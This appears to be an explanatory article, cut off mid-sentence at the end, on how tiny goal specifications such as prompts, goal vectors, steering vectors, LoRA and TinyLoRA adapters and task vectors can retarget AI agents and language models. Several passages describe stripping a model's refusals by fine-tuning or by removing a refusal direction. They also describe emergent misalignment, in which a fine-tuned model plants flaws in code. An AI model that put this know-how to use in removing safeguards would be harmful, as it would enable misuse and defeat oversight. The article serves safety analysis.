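# Safety risks of general agents that a tiny goal specification can retarget

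## What does it mean to retarget a general agent?

A general agent is an AI system that can pursue many goals in many settings. Building one is a long-standing aim of the field, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as one that perceives, reasons and acts effectively across diverse environments and tasks. The best-known examples today are large language models that write software, search the web and operate other programs for a user. Retargeting such an agent means changing what it pursues while leaving most of its skill intact.

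The goal specification is the part of the system, or the input to it, that determines which objective the agent's skill serves. It can be tiny compared with the agent, such as a sentence of instructions or a few thousand numbers added to a model that has billions. The skill is expensive to build, but the specification may be easy to write, copy or swap. This matters for safety because anyone who can change the specification can use the skill without having to build it.

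### Capability and goal

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines capabilities and alignment separately. Capabilities are the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, while alignment is its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. By these definitions, a system can be highly capable but badly aligned, and an observer cannot infer from a gain in skill how the system will use it.

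Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the separation a mathematical form. They define a general agent as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that takes two inputs: the history so far, h, and a goal, ψ. From these it produces the next action, a:

π(h, ψ) → a

The running example is a maintenance robot whose goal ψ is either to repair a broken machine or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. Changing ψ makes the robot pursue a different goal without changing its policy π. Competence is therefore defined over a set of goals. For each goal in the set, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

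Their main theorem helps to explain why an agent can apply existing skills to a new goal. Any agent that meets this standard for goals of more than one step must have learned an approximate model of which states tend to follow which actions in its environment. This knowledge is not specific to one goal, so the agent can use it for others. Richens and colleagues extract the model from the policy itself by giving the agent either-or goals and noting which option it pursues, since the choice gives information about which outcome is more attainable. The model's guaranteed accuracy improves as δ falls and as the goals get longer. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment with unchanging rules, which is very different from the conditions a language model faces on the internet.

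A language model's goals come partly from the text it reads and partly from habits it learned in training, so it also has no separate component for ψ. To see where a small change could alter those goals, one has to know a little about how engineers build the model.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The weights stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers that pass through the layers as the model processes a text, and they change with the text. A change to the weights therefore affects every later conversation, but a change to the activations lasts only while someone keeps applying it.

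Pretraining determines most of what the weights encode. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A finished chat model normally runs without the reward.

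Safety fine-tuning is training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. It adjusts some or all of the weights that hold the model's skills. Usually the model gained its knowledge in pretraining, and safety fine-tuning changed when the model uses it, so a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Four places for a goal specification

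The most familiar place to specify a model's goal is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Besides the user's request, it often includes a system prompt. This contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and the user may never see it. A prompt can point the model at a new task in seconds without changing the network's weights, but safety fine-tuning limits which prompts the model will act on.

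The goal ψ can also be a vector, a list of numbers that the agent receives as a separate input. This works because the designers trained the agent from the start to act on whatever vector they supplied. Such an agent is called a goal-conditioned policy. Prompt tuning is a similar method for language models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) explains that prompt tuning learns a few vectors and places them in front of the input, where words would otherwise go, without changing the pretrained weights.

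Someone can also change a model's activations, which are its internal representations of text. At a given layer, a model might represent each piece of text as 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A steering vector is a direction in that space that an operator adds or removes while the model runs, pushing its processing toward or away from whatever the direction represents, such as a formal tone. Chat models have a refusal direction, and removing it sharply reduces refusals.

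The last place is an adapter, a small set of trained numbers added to frozen weights. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a network's weight sits in large rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave such a matrix W₀ as it is and train a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-1 adapter for this matrix, B is a single column of 4,096 numbers and A is a single row of 4,096. Their product is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the adapter can change every weight, but it has only 8,192 adjustable numbers, one for every 2,048 weights in the original. In general, a rank-r adapter for an m by n matrix has (m + n) × r adjustable numbers. A whole model contains many such matrices, and Li and colleagues note that adapters often come to 1 or 2 percent of the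 full model.

For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the file that records a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred adapters take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. To switch tasks, a user subtracts one adapter's update, BA, from the model's weights and adds another's. LoRA was designed so that customization would take less storage and computation, which also makes an adapter a compact, portable goal specification.

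### Who can reach each place

Access depends mainly on whether the developer has published the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders send requests to it.

| Place | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anyone running the model, including its system prompt | Users write requests; the developer or the business offering the service controls the system prompt |
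| Goal vector | Anyone running the agent | The developer, unless the interface accepts vectors from customers |
| Activations | Anyone running the model with software that exposes its internals | The developer |
| Adapter | Anyone who can train one or download someone else's | The developer, and customers where a fine-tuning service exists |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall the copies, and users can switch off any filter shipped with the model. Users can also customize open-weight models without managing any hardware, through a rented service that AWS announced in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). The supported models include one with 120 billion parameters.

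Companies with closed models differ on which ones customers can retarget by training an adapter. Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025) listed the models each company let customers fine-tune. Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon. OpenAI offered its GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, and Google offered models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has since begun to withdraw self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed the service to organizations that hadn't used it before on May 7, 2026, and active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

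A closed model whose weights were stolen would move into the open-weight column of the table, and it might be more capable than any model whose weights are public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

### What counts as small

"Small" can refer to the number of parameters changed, the bits needed to store the change, the number of training examples used, or the money spent. Parameters and bits usually go together. For example, 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each make a 16-kilobyte file. But an update that is small by both measures can still require many examples or a lot of money. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports improving a model's arithmetic with an update of 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Training went through some 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, for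 a total of about 90,000 attempts.

Retargeting can also take little data and money. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported an early experiment on safeguards in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. A prompt changes no parameters and needs no training, though it may run to many pages. Data and money are more useful measures of who could retarget a model, since they determine who can afford to try. The number of parameters changed is a better measure of how little of the network has to be altered once someone has found the right change.

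### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model can find security flaws in software, and safety fine-tuning has taught it to refuse when a user wants to break into someone else's server. Removing that refusal makes the model comply. The goal still comes from the user's prompt, and the model may handle ordinary requests just as before. In effect, the change lets users direct the model toward this goal by prompting, which safety fine-tuning had prevented.

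Changing a model's dispositions is different from removing its refusals. A model with changed dispositions might plant flaws in code that a customer asked for in good faith. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves harmfully in many situations after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Harmless requests help distinguish the two changes, because a model that has only stopped refusing should answer them normally, while one with changed dispositions may do harm that nobody asked for.

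Neither change would create the danger if the model knew nothing about security flaws. Somebody would have to teach it, and teaching a new skill is not retargeting. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because a higher test score after fine-tuning can also come from elicitation, or bringing out an ability the model already has. Still, work on pretraining data suggests that the distinction is real. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent studies that leaving an entire scientific or engineering domain out of the pretraining data can build a fairly durable safeguard, while filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, does not. The evidence is uneven, and one attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, proved ineffective, but it fits the idea that missing knowledge is harder to restore than a habit is to change. A single fine-tuning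 run can alter refusals, dispositions and skills together, so an evaluation that measures only one of them will miss changes in the others.

### How harm could follow

The most obvious route is deliberate misuse, in which someone weakens a capable model's safeguards by tampering with its weights or activations, then uses it for a harmful task. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to do this and worry mainly about highly motivated actors. Even they may not succeed. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, removing a model's capacity to refuse is uncertain to work on the largest models and often damages the model's performance.

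Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause harm by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* found that benign, commonly used datasets could weaken safeguards, though less than examples chosen for that purpose. Later reviews of the evidence in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describe the same effect. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork could therefore make it less safe and have no reason to suspect it.

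Retargeting can also concentrate power without any safeguard failing. If one agent does the work of many people, and a short text or small file determines whom it serves, then whoever can edit that text or file has a great deal of power over the work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies partly on whether they disclose their system prompts and the documents that set out how their models should behave, and it credits Anthropic with publishing both. Such disclosure lets outsiders read the instructions a company says it uses, but it doesn't let them check whether an adapter or a steering vector is also in use.

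## How can an agent be built to take its goal as a vector?

Reinforcement learning usually produces an agent with one goal. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, and training adjusts its policy π to increase the total reward. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The Q-value is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

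Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E means the average over everything that might happen. An agent with accurate Q-values can act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value. But each Q-value mixes knowledge of the world with one reward, so a delivery robot's Q-values for one address are of little use for another, even though the streets are the same. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning avoids this by making the goal an input.

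### Goals as places to reach

Universal value function approximators, which Schaul and colleagues described in 2015, add the goal g to the inputs of the network that estimates Q-values:

Q(s, a, g; θ) ≈ the best achievable Q(s, a) when the goal is g

Here θ stands for the network's weights, which are the same for every goal. After training on many addresses, the network can estimate Q-values for a new address, as long as it resembles the ones used in training.

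Early in training, though, such an agent rarely reaches its goal, so it earns almost no reward to learn from. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns failures into useful examples. Suppose a robot sets out for room 12 and ends up in room 7. The algorithm stores the trip a second time as a successful attempt to reach room 7. For the last step, from s to s′, the change is:

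(s, a, s′, g = room 12, r = 0) → (s, a, s′, g′ = room 7, r = 1)

Both methods suit goals of reaching a particular state, but many goals involve a trade-off, such as delivering parcels quickly without damaging the building.

### Successor features and the broken vase

Successor features handle trade-offs by describing each state with a list of numbers, φ(s), called features. One feature might be 1 when the robot has just delivered a parcel, and another might be 1 when it has just broken a vase. The goal is a list of weights, z, with one weight for each feature. The reward is r(s) = φ(s)·z, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The agent learns to predict the discounted total of each feature, F, and the Q-value follows:

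F(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Q(s, a) = F(s, a)·z

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second line holds because z is the same at every step, so it can be moved outside the sum. An operator who has example rewards but no weights can use linear regression to find the z that best reproduces those rewards.

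For example, a robot might have to choose between two routes. The fast route makes 6 deliveries and breaks 1 vase, and the careful route makes 5 deliveries and breaks none. The first number in z is the value of each delivery, and the second is the value of each broken vase.

| Route | Feature totals | Score with z = (1, −2) | Score with z = (1, 2) | Score with z = (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
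| Fast | (6, 1) | 4 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Careful | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With z = (1, −2), the careful route scores 5 and the destructive route scores 4. Changing z to (1, 2) leaves the careful route at 5 but raises the destructive route to 8. Only one sign has changed, and the robot's knowledge of the building and its ability to move around it stay the same. Given z = (1, 2), an agent with a good policy for every z would also look for routes that break more vases.

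The last column shows a less obvious failure. The weight on broken vases is still negative, but the penalty is too small to outweigh one extra delivery, so the robot breaks the vase. The robot takes the fast route whenever the second number is above −1, so an operator has to set both the sign and the size of the weight correctly.

### Learning the features

Someone still has to choose the features, and if the designer forgets to include a feature for vases, the agent cannot take them into account. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed forward-backward representations, a method that learns features from experience without any rewards.

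The derivation starts with where a policy leads. The successor measure, M, is the expected number of future visits to a state s′, with later visits discounted, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

M(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′)

M contains no reward. To get the Q-value for any reward r, multiply the expected visits to each state by the reward there and add up the results over all states s′:

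Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

For most environments M is far too large to store. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, it has a billion entries for every policy. The method therefore approximates M with two smaller objects, F and B, each of which produces a list of d numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

The forward representation, F, summarizes where the agent will go from s if it follows the policy for z. The backward representation, B, summarizes how an agent can get to s′. The last term, ρ(s′), is the share of the training data in which s′ appears. With d = 100, F and B need about 11 million entries for a given z, instead of a billion. In practice, neural networks compute F and B.

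The next step is to put this approximation into the formula for Q. F does not depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′)

The remaining sum is the average, over the training data, of the reward times B. It is a list of d numbers, and it serves as the goal vector:

z = E[r(s′) B(s′)]

With that z, the Q-value is simply F(s, a, z)·z, so the policy is to choose the action with the highest value:

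π_z(s) = the action a that maximizes F(s, a, z)·z

If the approximation is exact, F(s, a, z)·z is the true Q-value of π_z. Since π_z always picks the action with the highest Q-value, changing its action in any state would not improve it, which in reinforcement learning means the policy is optimal. Touati and Ollivier also bound the loss from approximation errors. If the predicted visits, relative to ρ, are wrong by at most ε on average from every starting point, the policy's total reward falls short of the best possible total by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.98, that is 150ε times the largest reward.

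Training needs only a record of which states followed which actions. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random z and adjusts F and B to make their predictions consistent from one step to the next. The predicted visits from the current state should equal the current visit plus γ times the predicted visits from the next state. This is hard because F and the policy depend on each other, so training has to find both together.

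Once training is over, setting a goal takes very little work. To reach a single target, the operator sets z = B(target). To reach it while avoiding a list of forbidden states, Touati and Ollivier subtract the forbidden states' vectors:

z = B(target) − λ[B(forbidden₁) + B(forbidden₂) + …]

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. This is the vase example with learned features, and a negative λ would reward the agent for visiting the states it was supposed to avoid.

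### What these agents can do

Researchers call this kind of agent a behavioral foundation model. It is pretrained without task rewards, and a vector supplied later specifies its task. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) built one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. Its goal vector has 256 numbers and its policy network has 31.9 million weights, or about 125,000 for each number in the vector. They trained it in simulation with 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, and then ran it on the real robot.

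The same fixed policy accepts three kinds of goal. For a pose, z is the B vector of that pose. For a recorded movement, such as a dance or a walk, a sequence of z vectors follows the movement. For a reward, such as one for moving at a given speed, the formula above gives z. Adding rewards together let the robot combine skills, for example by walking backward with its arms raised.

Li and colleagues also changed what the robot did by searching for a better z, without changing any weights. When the robot carried a 4-kilogram load on its torso, its first attempt to stand on one leg ended in a collision within 5 seconds. A revised z kept it balanced for more than 15 seconds. A similar search over sequences of z reduced the tracking error on a leap by about 29 percent after friction with the ground changed.

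An ordinary reward adds up step by step, but some goals depend on the whole pattern of an agent's behavior, such as exploring every area evenly or keeping total exposure to a hazard under a limit. To extend the approach to such goals, *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) trains policies that retain some randomness, then tries 1,024 values of z for each goal and keeps the one with the best predicted result. Across seven kinds of objective in a toy environment, this method averaged 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the standard one. On the objective with a constraint, it scored 0.65 and the standard method scored 0, but the uncertainty on the 0.65 was ±0.52 over three training runs, so the method is far from dependable for imposing a limit.

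Jajoo and colleagues use a simpler way to learn features, training them to predict the features of the next state. On its own, this makes the features of different states increasingly alike and reduces the range of rewards they can express, so a second training term keeps them distinct. The method is competitive with forward-backward representations, but results vary by task. A simulated four-legged robot scored 733 at jumping, against 567 with forward-backward representations, but a two-legged one scored 493 at flipping, against 977. With data from a narrow range of behavior, the simpler method beat all the alternatives on five of six tasks.

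The standard formula may also fail to find the z that selects a good policy, even when the agent has one. The formula averages over the training data, so common states count most even when the states that matter for a task are rare. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, start from the standard z and improve it with a search that considers where each candidate would lead the agent. Without changing the networks, this raised the average score on 16 simulated tasks by about 6 percent, from 592.5 to 627.2. A test of the standard z may therefore underestimate what an agent can do for someone who searches for a better one.

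The rewards used in training also poorly predict which goals an agent can follow later. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-free learning with training on a single reward, for walking, in 10,000 variations of a simulated two-legged robot. The agent then learned to follow new rewards for crouching and walking backward by adjusting z over repeated attempts, while an agent trained only to earn rewards did not. However, the new method failed on five unfamiliar tasks that involved handling objects.

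### What limits the choice of goal

A vector of 256 numbers cannot describe every possible reward. The agent can pursue a goal well only if a weighted sum of its learned features comes close to the reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, or 100,000 in the example with 10,000 states and 10 actions. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also find no guarantee that the usual training procedure converges to the right answer. A simpler version, which learns F and B for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once, scored 24 percent higher on average.

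*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) explains that the learned features capture the main long-range patterns in an environment but blur rewards that depend on exact position. The paper's method lets some features depend on the part of z already computed, so a rough location can determine which finer features come next. This improved goal-reaching by 15 percent for a simulated robot arm. Blurring could matter for safety if a safe action and a harmful one are only a few centimeters apart.

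Any part of a reward that has no correlation with the features adds nothing to z. That part could be a harmful goal, but it could equally be the penalty for breaking vases, in which case the operator would get a valid z and an agent that ignores the penalty. Comparing the intended reward with φ(s)·z on sample states would reveal the loss, provided the samples include broken vases.

Pretraining data limits the agent too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) reports that forward-backward representations overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and that the problem gets worse as the data becomes smaller or less varied. In one maze experiment, Jeen removed every leftward move from the training data. The standard agent overvalued the missing moves and failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that assigned lower values to unfamiliar actions reached both.

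Changes in the environment cause a different kind of error. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on several layouts of walls and doors. The standard method averaged its predictions over the layouts and produced a policy that suited none of them. Agents that first inferred the current conditions from a short record of movement earned up to twice as much reward. The same z can therefore lead to different behavior when the environment changes, even if nobody has tampered with z.

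Some designs narrow the range of behavior deliberately. During training, the BFM-Zero policy maximizes a sum of three terms:

F·z + 0.05 Q_human + 0.02 Q_body

Q_human is higher for movements that resemble the human recordings. Q_body penalizes physical problems such as reaching a joint's limit, slipping or the robot hitting itself. The two extra terms make the robot's movements more natural and protect its hardware, but they also discourage unusual behavior that might achieve the goal z better. Li and colleagues report that the range and quality of the robot's behavior depend on the motions used in training.

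### An agent with no goal of its own

The mathematics of forward-backward representations gives the agent no default goal. In Touati and Ollivier's method, z and −z are equally likely during training, so the agent practices for each reward as much as for its opposite. If z is all zeros, every action scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. In the version by Bagatella and colleagues, this makes the agent act at random.

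This training also gives the agent no reason to protect its current goal. The Q-value for z is calculated as if the agent will follow π_z indefinitely, so it doesn't account for the possibility that someone will replace z. Training that rewarded an agent over periods in which its goal changed might give it such a reason. Even with a fixed z, an agent might gather resources because they help with its current task, which is the concern behind theorems about power-seeking. Still, the basic design makes the agent easy to correct, and for the same reason the agent won't resist someone who wants to misuse it.

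Safety therefore depends heavily on who chooses z. A complete BFM-Zero goal vector takes about a kilobyte at 32 bits per number, and the robot has no refusals for an attacker to remove. Honest operators can also make mistakes when they translate a reward into z. Li and colleagues found that different samples of training data gave different vectors for the same reward, and a few vectors for standing still performed very badly.

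A developer could also restrict which vectors the agent accepts. In the vase example, where deliveries are worth 1, the agent could reject any z whose second number is above −1. Learned features have no labels on which to base such a rule, but F and B together predict how often the agent will visit a forbidden state under a given z. A filter could use that prediction to reject a vector before the robot moves, though the predictions may not be accurate enough. When Bagatella and colleagues used F and B to search for a z that satisfied a constraint, the score was 0. It rose to 0.65 only when they trained a separate model to predict where the agent would go.

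Restrictions trained into the policy's weights are harder to bypass by changing z. For example, BFM-Zero penalized damaging movements during training, and a new z does not remove the effect of those penalties on the policy. The policy may still make such movements, because training weighed the penalties against the goal. Someone with access to the weights could also weaken the restrictions by retraining the policy or altering it with a task vector.

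A developer can add a further safeguard by choosing which features to train B on. Touati and Ollivier show that B can be trained on only part of the state, such as the agent's position, which limits rewards to that part. Leaving people's locations out of B would make it harder to write a z that sends a robot after someone, though a determined operator might still use a substitute, such as the room where that person works. The omission would also prevent a responsible operator from writing a z that makes the robot keep its distance from people.

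## How small a change can redirect a language model?

Unlike behavioral foundation models, most language models have no input for a goal vector, so redirecting one without a prompt requires changing its weights or activations. Even in a model with billions of weights, a useful change to them can have very few degrees of freedom (numbers that vary independently).

### Intrinsic dimension

The idea comes from an experiment that Chunyuan Li and colleagues described in 2018. They froze a network's weights at their starting values, θ₀, and trained a much shorter list of d numbers, x. A fixed random matrix, P, spread those numbers over all the weights:

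θ = θ₀ + Px

They then raised d until the network performed 90 percent as well as one trained in the usual way, and called that value of d the task's intrinsic dimension.

A random search space this small can contain a good solution only if good solutions are plentiful. A random line through a room will almost certainly miss a given point, but a long enough line will cross almost any flat surface. In the same way, a random slice with a few hundred dimensions will meet the set of good weights only if that set extends in nearly every other direction.

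In 2020 Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to fine-tuning, with a pretrained model's weights as θ₀. They trained 200 numbers to bring RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, to 90 percent of its fully fine-tuned performance on a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks.

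### TinyLoRA

Morris and colleagues note that even a rank-1 LoRA adapter for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 3 million numbers. Adapters made with their own method, TinyLoRA, can have as few as one.

The method starts from singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix W into pairs of directions, one for its input and one for its output, and gives each pair a strength. TinyLoRA keeps the r strongest pairs, with the output directions in U, the strengths in Σ and the input directions in V. It then changes how those pairs combine:

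W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed r by r grid of random numbers, and training adjusts only the multipliers, v₁ to vᵤ. In the main experiments r is 2, so each P has four entries. Many matrices can share the same multipliers, so 13 numbers can alter a whole model.

The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The model solved 76 percent of the test problems before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters and 95 percent with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120.

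Morris and colleagues also report a starting score of 88.2 percent for the same model on the same test. The 76 percent score comes from the runs trained on GSM8K alone, while the higher score comes from runs trained on harder problems from a collection called MATH, using the settings of an earlier project, SimpleRL. In the MATH runs, training 13 numbers raised the GSM8K score by less than 4 points, to 91.8 percent. Since the untrained model is identical, the 12-point gap between the starting scores probably comes from differences in prompting and evaluation. A different prompt may therefore have been enough to produce much of the 15-point gain without any training.

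The runs on harder problems left more room for improvement. This table gives average scores on six math benchmarks and, for each adapter, its gain as a share of the gain from training every weight.

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 |
| 16 (3B) or 13 (7B) | 37.1 (29% of full gain) | 50.1 (66%) |
| 252 (3B) or 196 (7B) | 45.0 (80%) | 53.2 (87%) |
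| All weights | 48.0 | 55.2 |

The larger model came closer to its full gain with fewer numbers, and Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. They suggest that a handful of numbers might be enough to train models with trillions of weights for many tasks, though they are extrapolating from far smaller models.

One explanation for the advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model has less information to absorb. A worked solution may contain hundreds of words, and supervised training pushes the model to reproduce all of them, including accidents of phrasing that are irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, each attempt is scored only as right or wrong. That score provides at most one bit of information, which concerns only the answer, so a tiny adapter has room for it.

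Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) complicate this explanation in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained TinyLoRA adapters to match a stronger teacher model's word-by-word probabilities on text written by the adapted model. This training signal is far denser than a right-or-wrong reward, yet the method produced rewards about 10 percent higher on math than direct reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own answers may matter as much as the sparseness of the reward.

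### What 208 bits can carry

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, as much as the sentence "Show your working in full." at 8 bits per character. The adapter therefore has 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, or about 4 × 10⁶², and can select one model from an enormous range of slightly different ones.

The adapter can store almost no content, however. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so the adapter has less than 0.03 bits for each, too little to record even whether the answer is odd or even. It cannot hold the rules of arithmetic or the meanings of English words. Those have to come from the frozen weights, which take up about 122 billion bits.

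Zhu and colleagues counted only the trained numbers toward an adapter's length, because anyone with the base model can recompute U, Σ and V from its weights and regenerate the random grids from a known seed. Their adapters for Qwen3.5-4B had 3,984 trained numbers, each rounded to one of five values. After compression, the adapters took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for math and 7,987 (about a kilobyte) for database queries. They kept 84 to 97 percent of the accuracy of their teachers, which were much larger LoRA adapters.

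A short description also limits how much an adapter can memorize. Suppose it takes C bits and training used m problems. With high probability, its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is below its training accuracy by no more than about

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

plus some smaller terms. For the math adapter, C is 7,726 and m is 456,285, which gives 7.7 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues' complete bounds guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, an accuracy 9 to 51 points above the base model's, depending on the subject. Memorized answers cannot account for gains like these.

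The adapter probably selects a behavior the weights already support. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Some of the improvement can also come from learning the answer format. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on database queries, the average reward was 0.04 for the base model and 0.64 for the adapted model. The reward subtracted a point for a malformed answer, so learning the required format would have raised the score even if the model had learned nothing about databases.

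Selecting among a model's existing skills can be enough to cause harm, since small adapters can also remove a chat model's refusals or make it misbehave broadly. A low bit count shows that the adapter doesn't contain the skill, but not how close the original model was to using it. The 4 × 10⁶² possible models may include some that behave in ways the original never would, whatever the prompt.

### Is Qwen a special case?

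Most of the strong results come from one family of models, Qwen. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the adapter may partly be bringing out memorized material, and the results would be weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

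In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 2,098 training runs. Training just four numbers with reinforcement learning improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. Training four or fewer improved the base versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek by at most 1.9 points. Training 256 numbers raised Qwen's gain to 16.9 points, and a LoRA adapter with 81 million raised it to 28.5. The chat version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained only 2.9 points even with LoRA. Morris and colleagues improved that same chat model by 10 points on MATH-500 with 13 numbers, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how researchers prompt and score the model.

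When an adapter has very few numbers, finding good values can also take little computation. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries some values, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses the results so far to choose the next values. With at most four trained numbers, and averaged over four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the search needed about 2,000 generated answers to beat the final result of reinforcement learning, which used 101,000. It needed only enough memory to run the model. The advantage faded from eight numbers upward, and with 64 or more the search did worse than reinforcement learning.

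### Adding and subtracting tasks

Another way to redirect a model is to reuse the changes that earlier fine-tuning made. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

A task vector has an entry for every weight, so it can be as large as the model, although an adapter can often store it compactly. Using it takes very little work. Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task arithmetic in 2022, added task vectors to give a model several tasks and subtracted them to take a task away. The number λ sets the strength of the edit:

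Addition: θ_new = θ_before + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

Negation: θ_new = θ_before − λτ_A

In experiments with image classifiers, negating a task vector sharply reduced accuracy on the chosen task and left other tasks largely intact. Adding task vectors involves more of a compromise. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pretrained image model averaged 48.1 percent accuracy on eight tasks, while eight separately fine-tuned copies averaged 90.5 percent. Adding all eight task vectors to one model gave 69.0 percent, and accuracy on two of the tasks was lower than before the edit.

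Addition works as well as it does because the fine-tuned models share a starting point. Two networks trained from scratch may store the same feature in different places, so averaging their weights mixes up unrelated features. Fine-tuning one pretrained model twice leaves most features where they were. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for two trained models, θ₁ and θ₂. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, is higher for their average than the mean of their separate losses by at most

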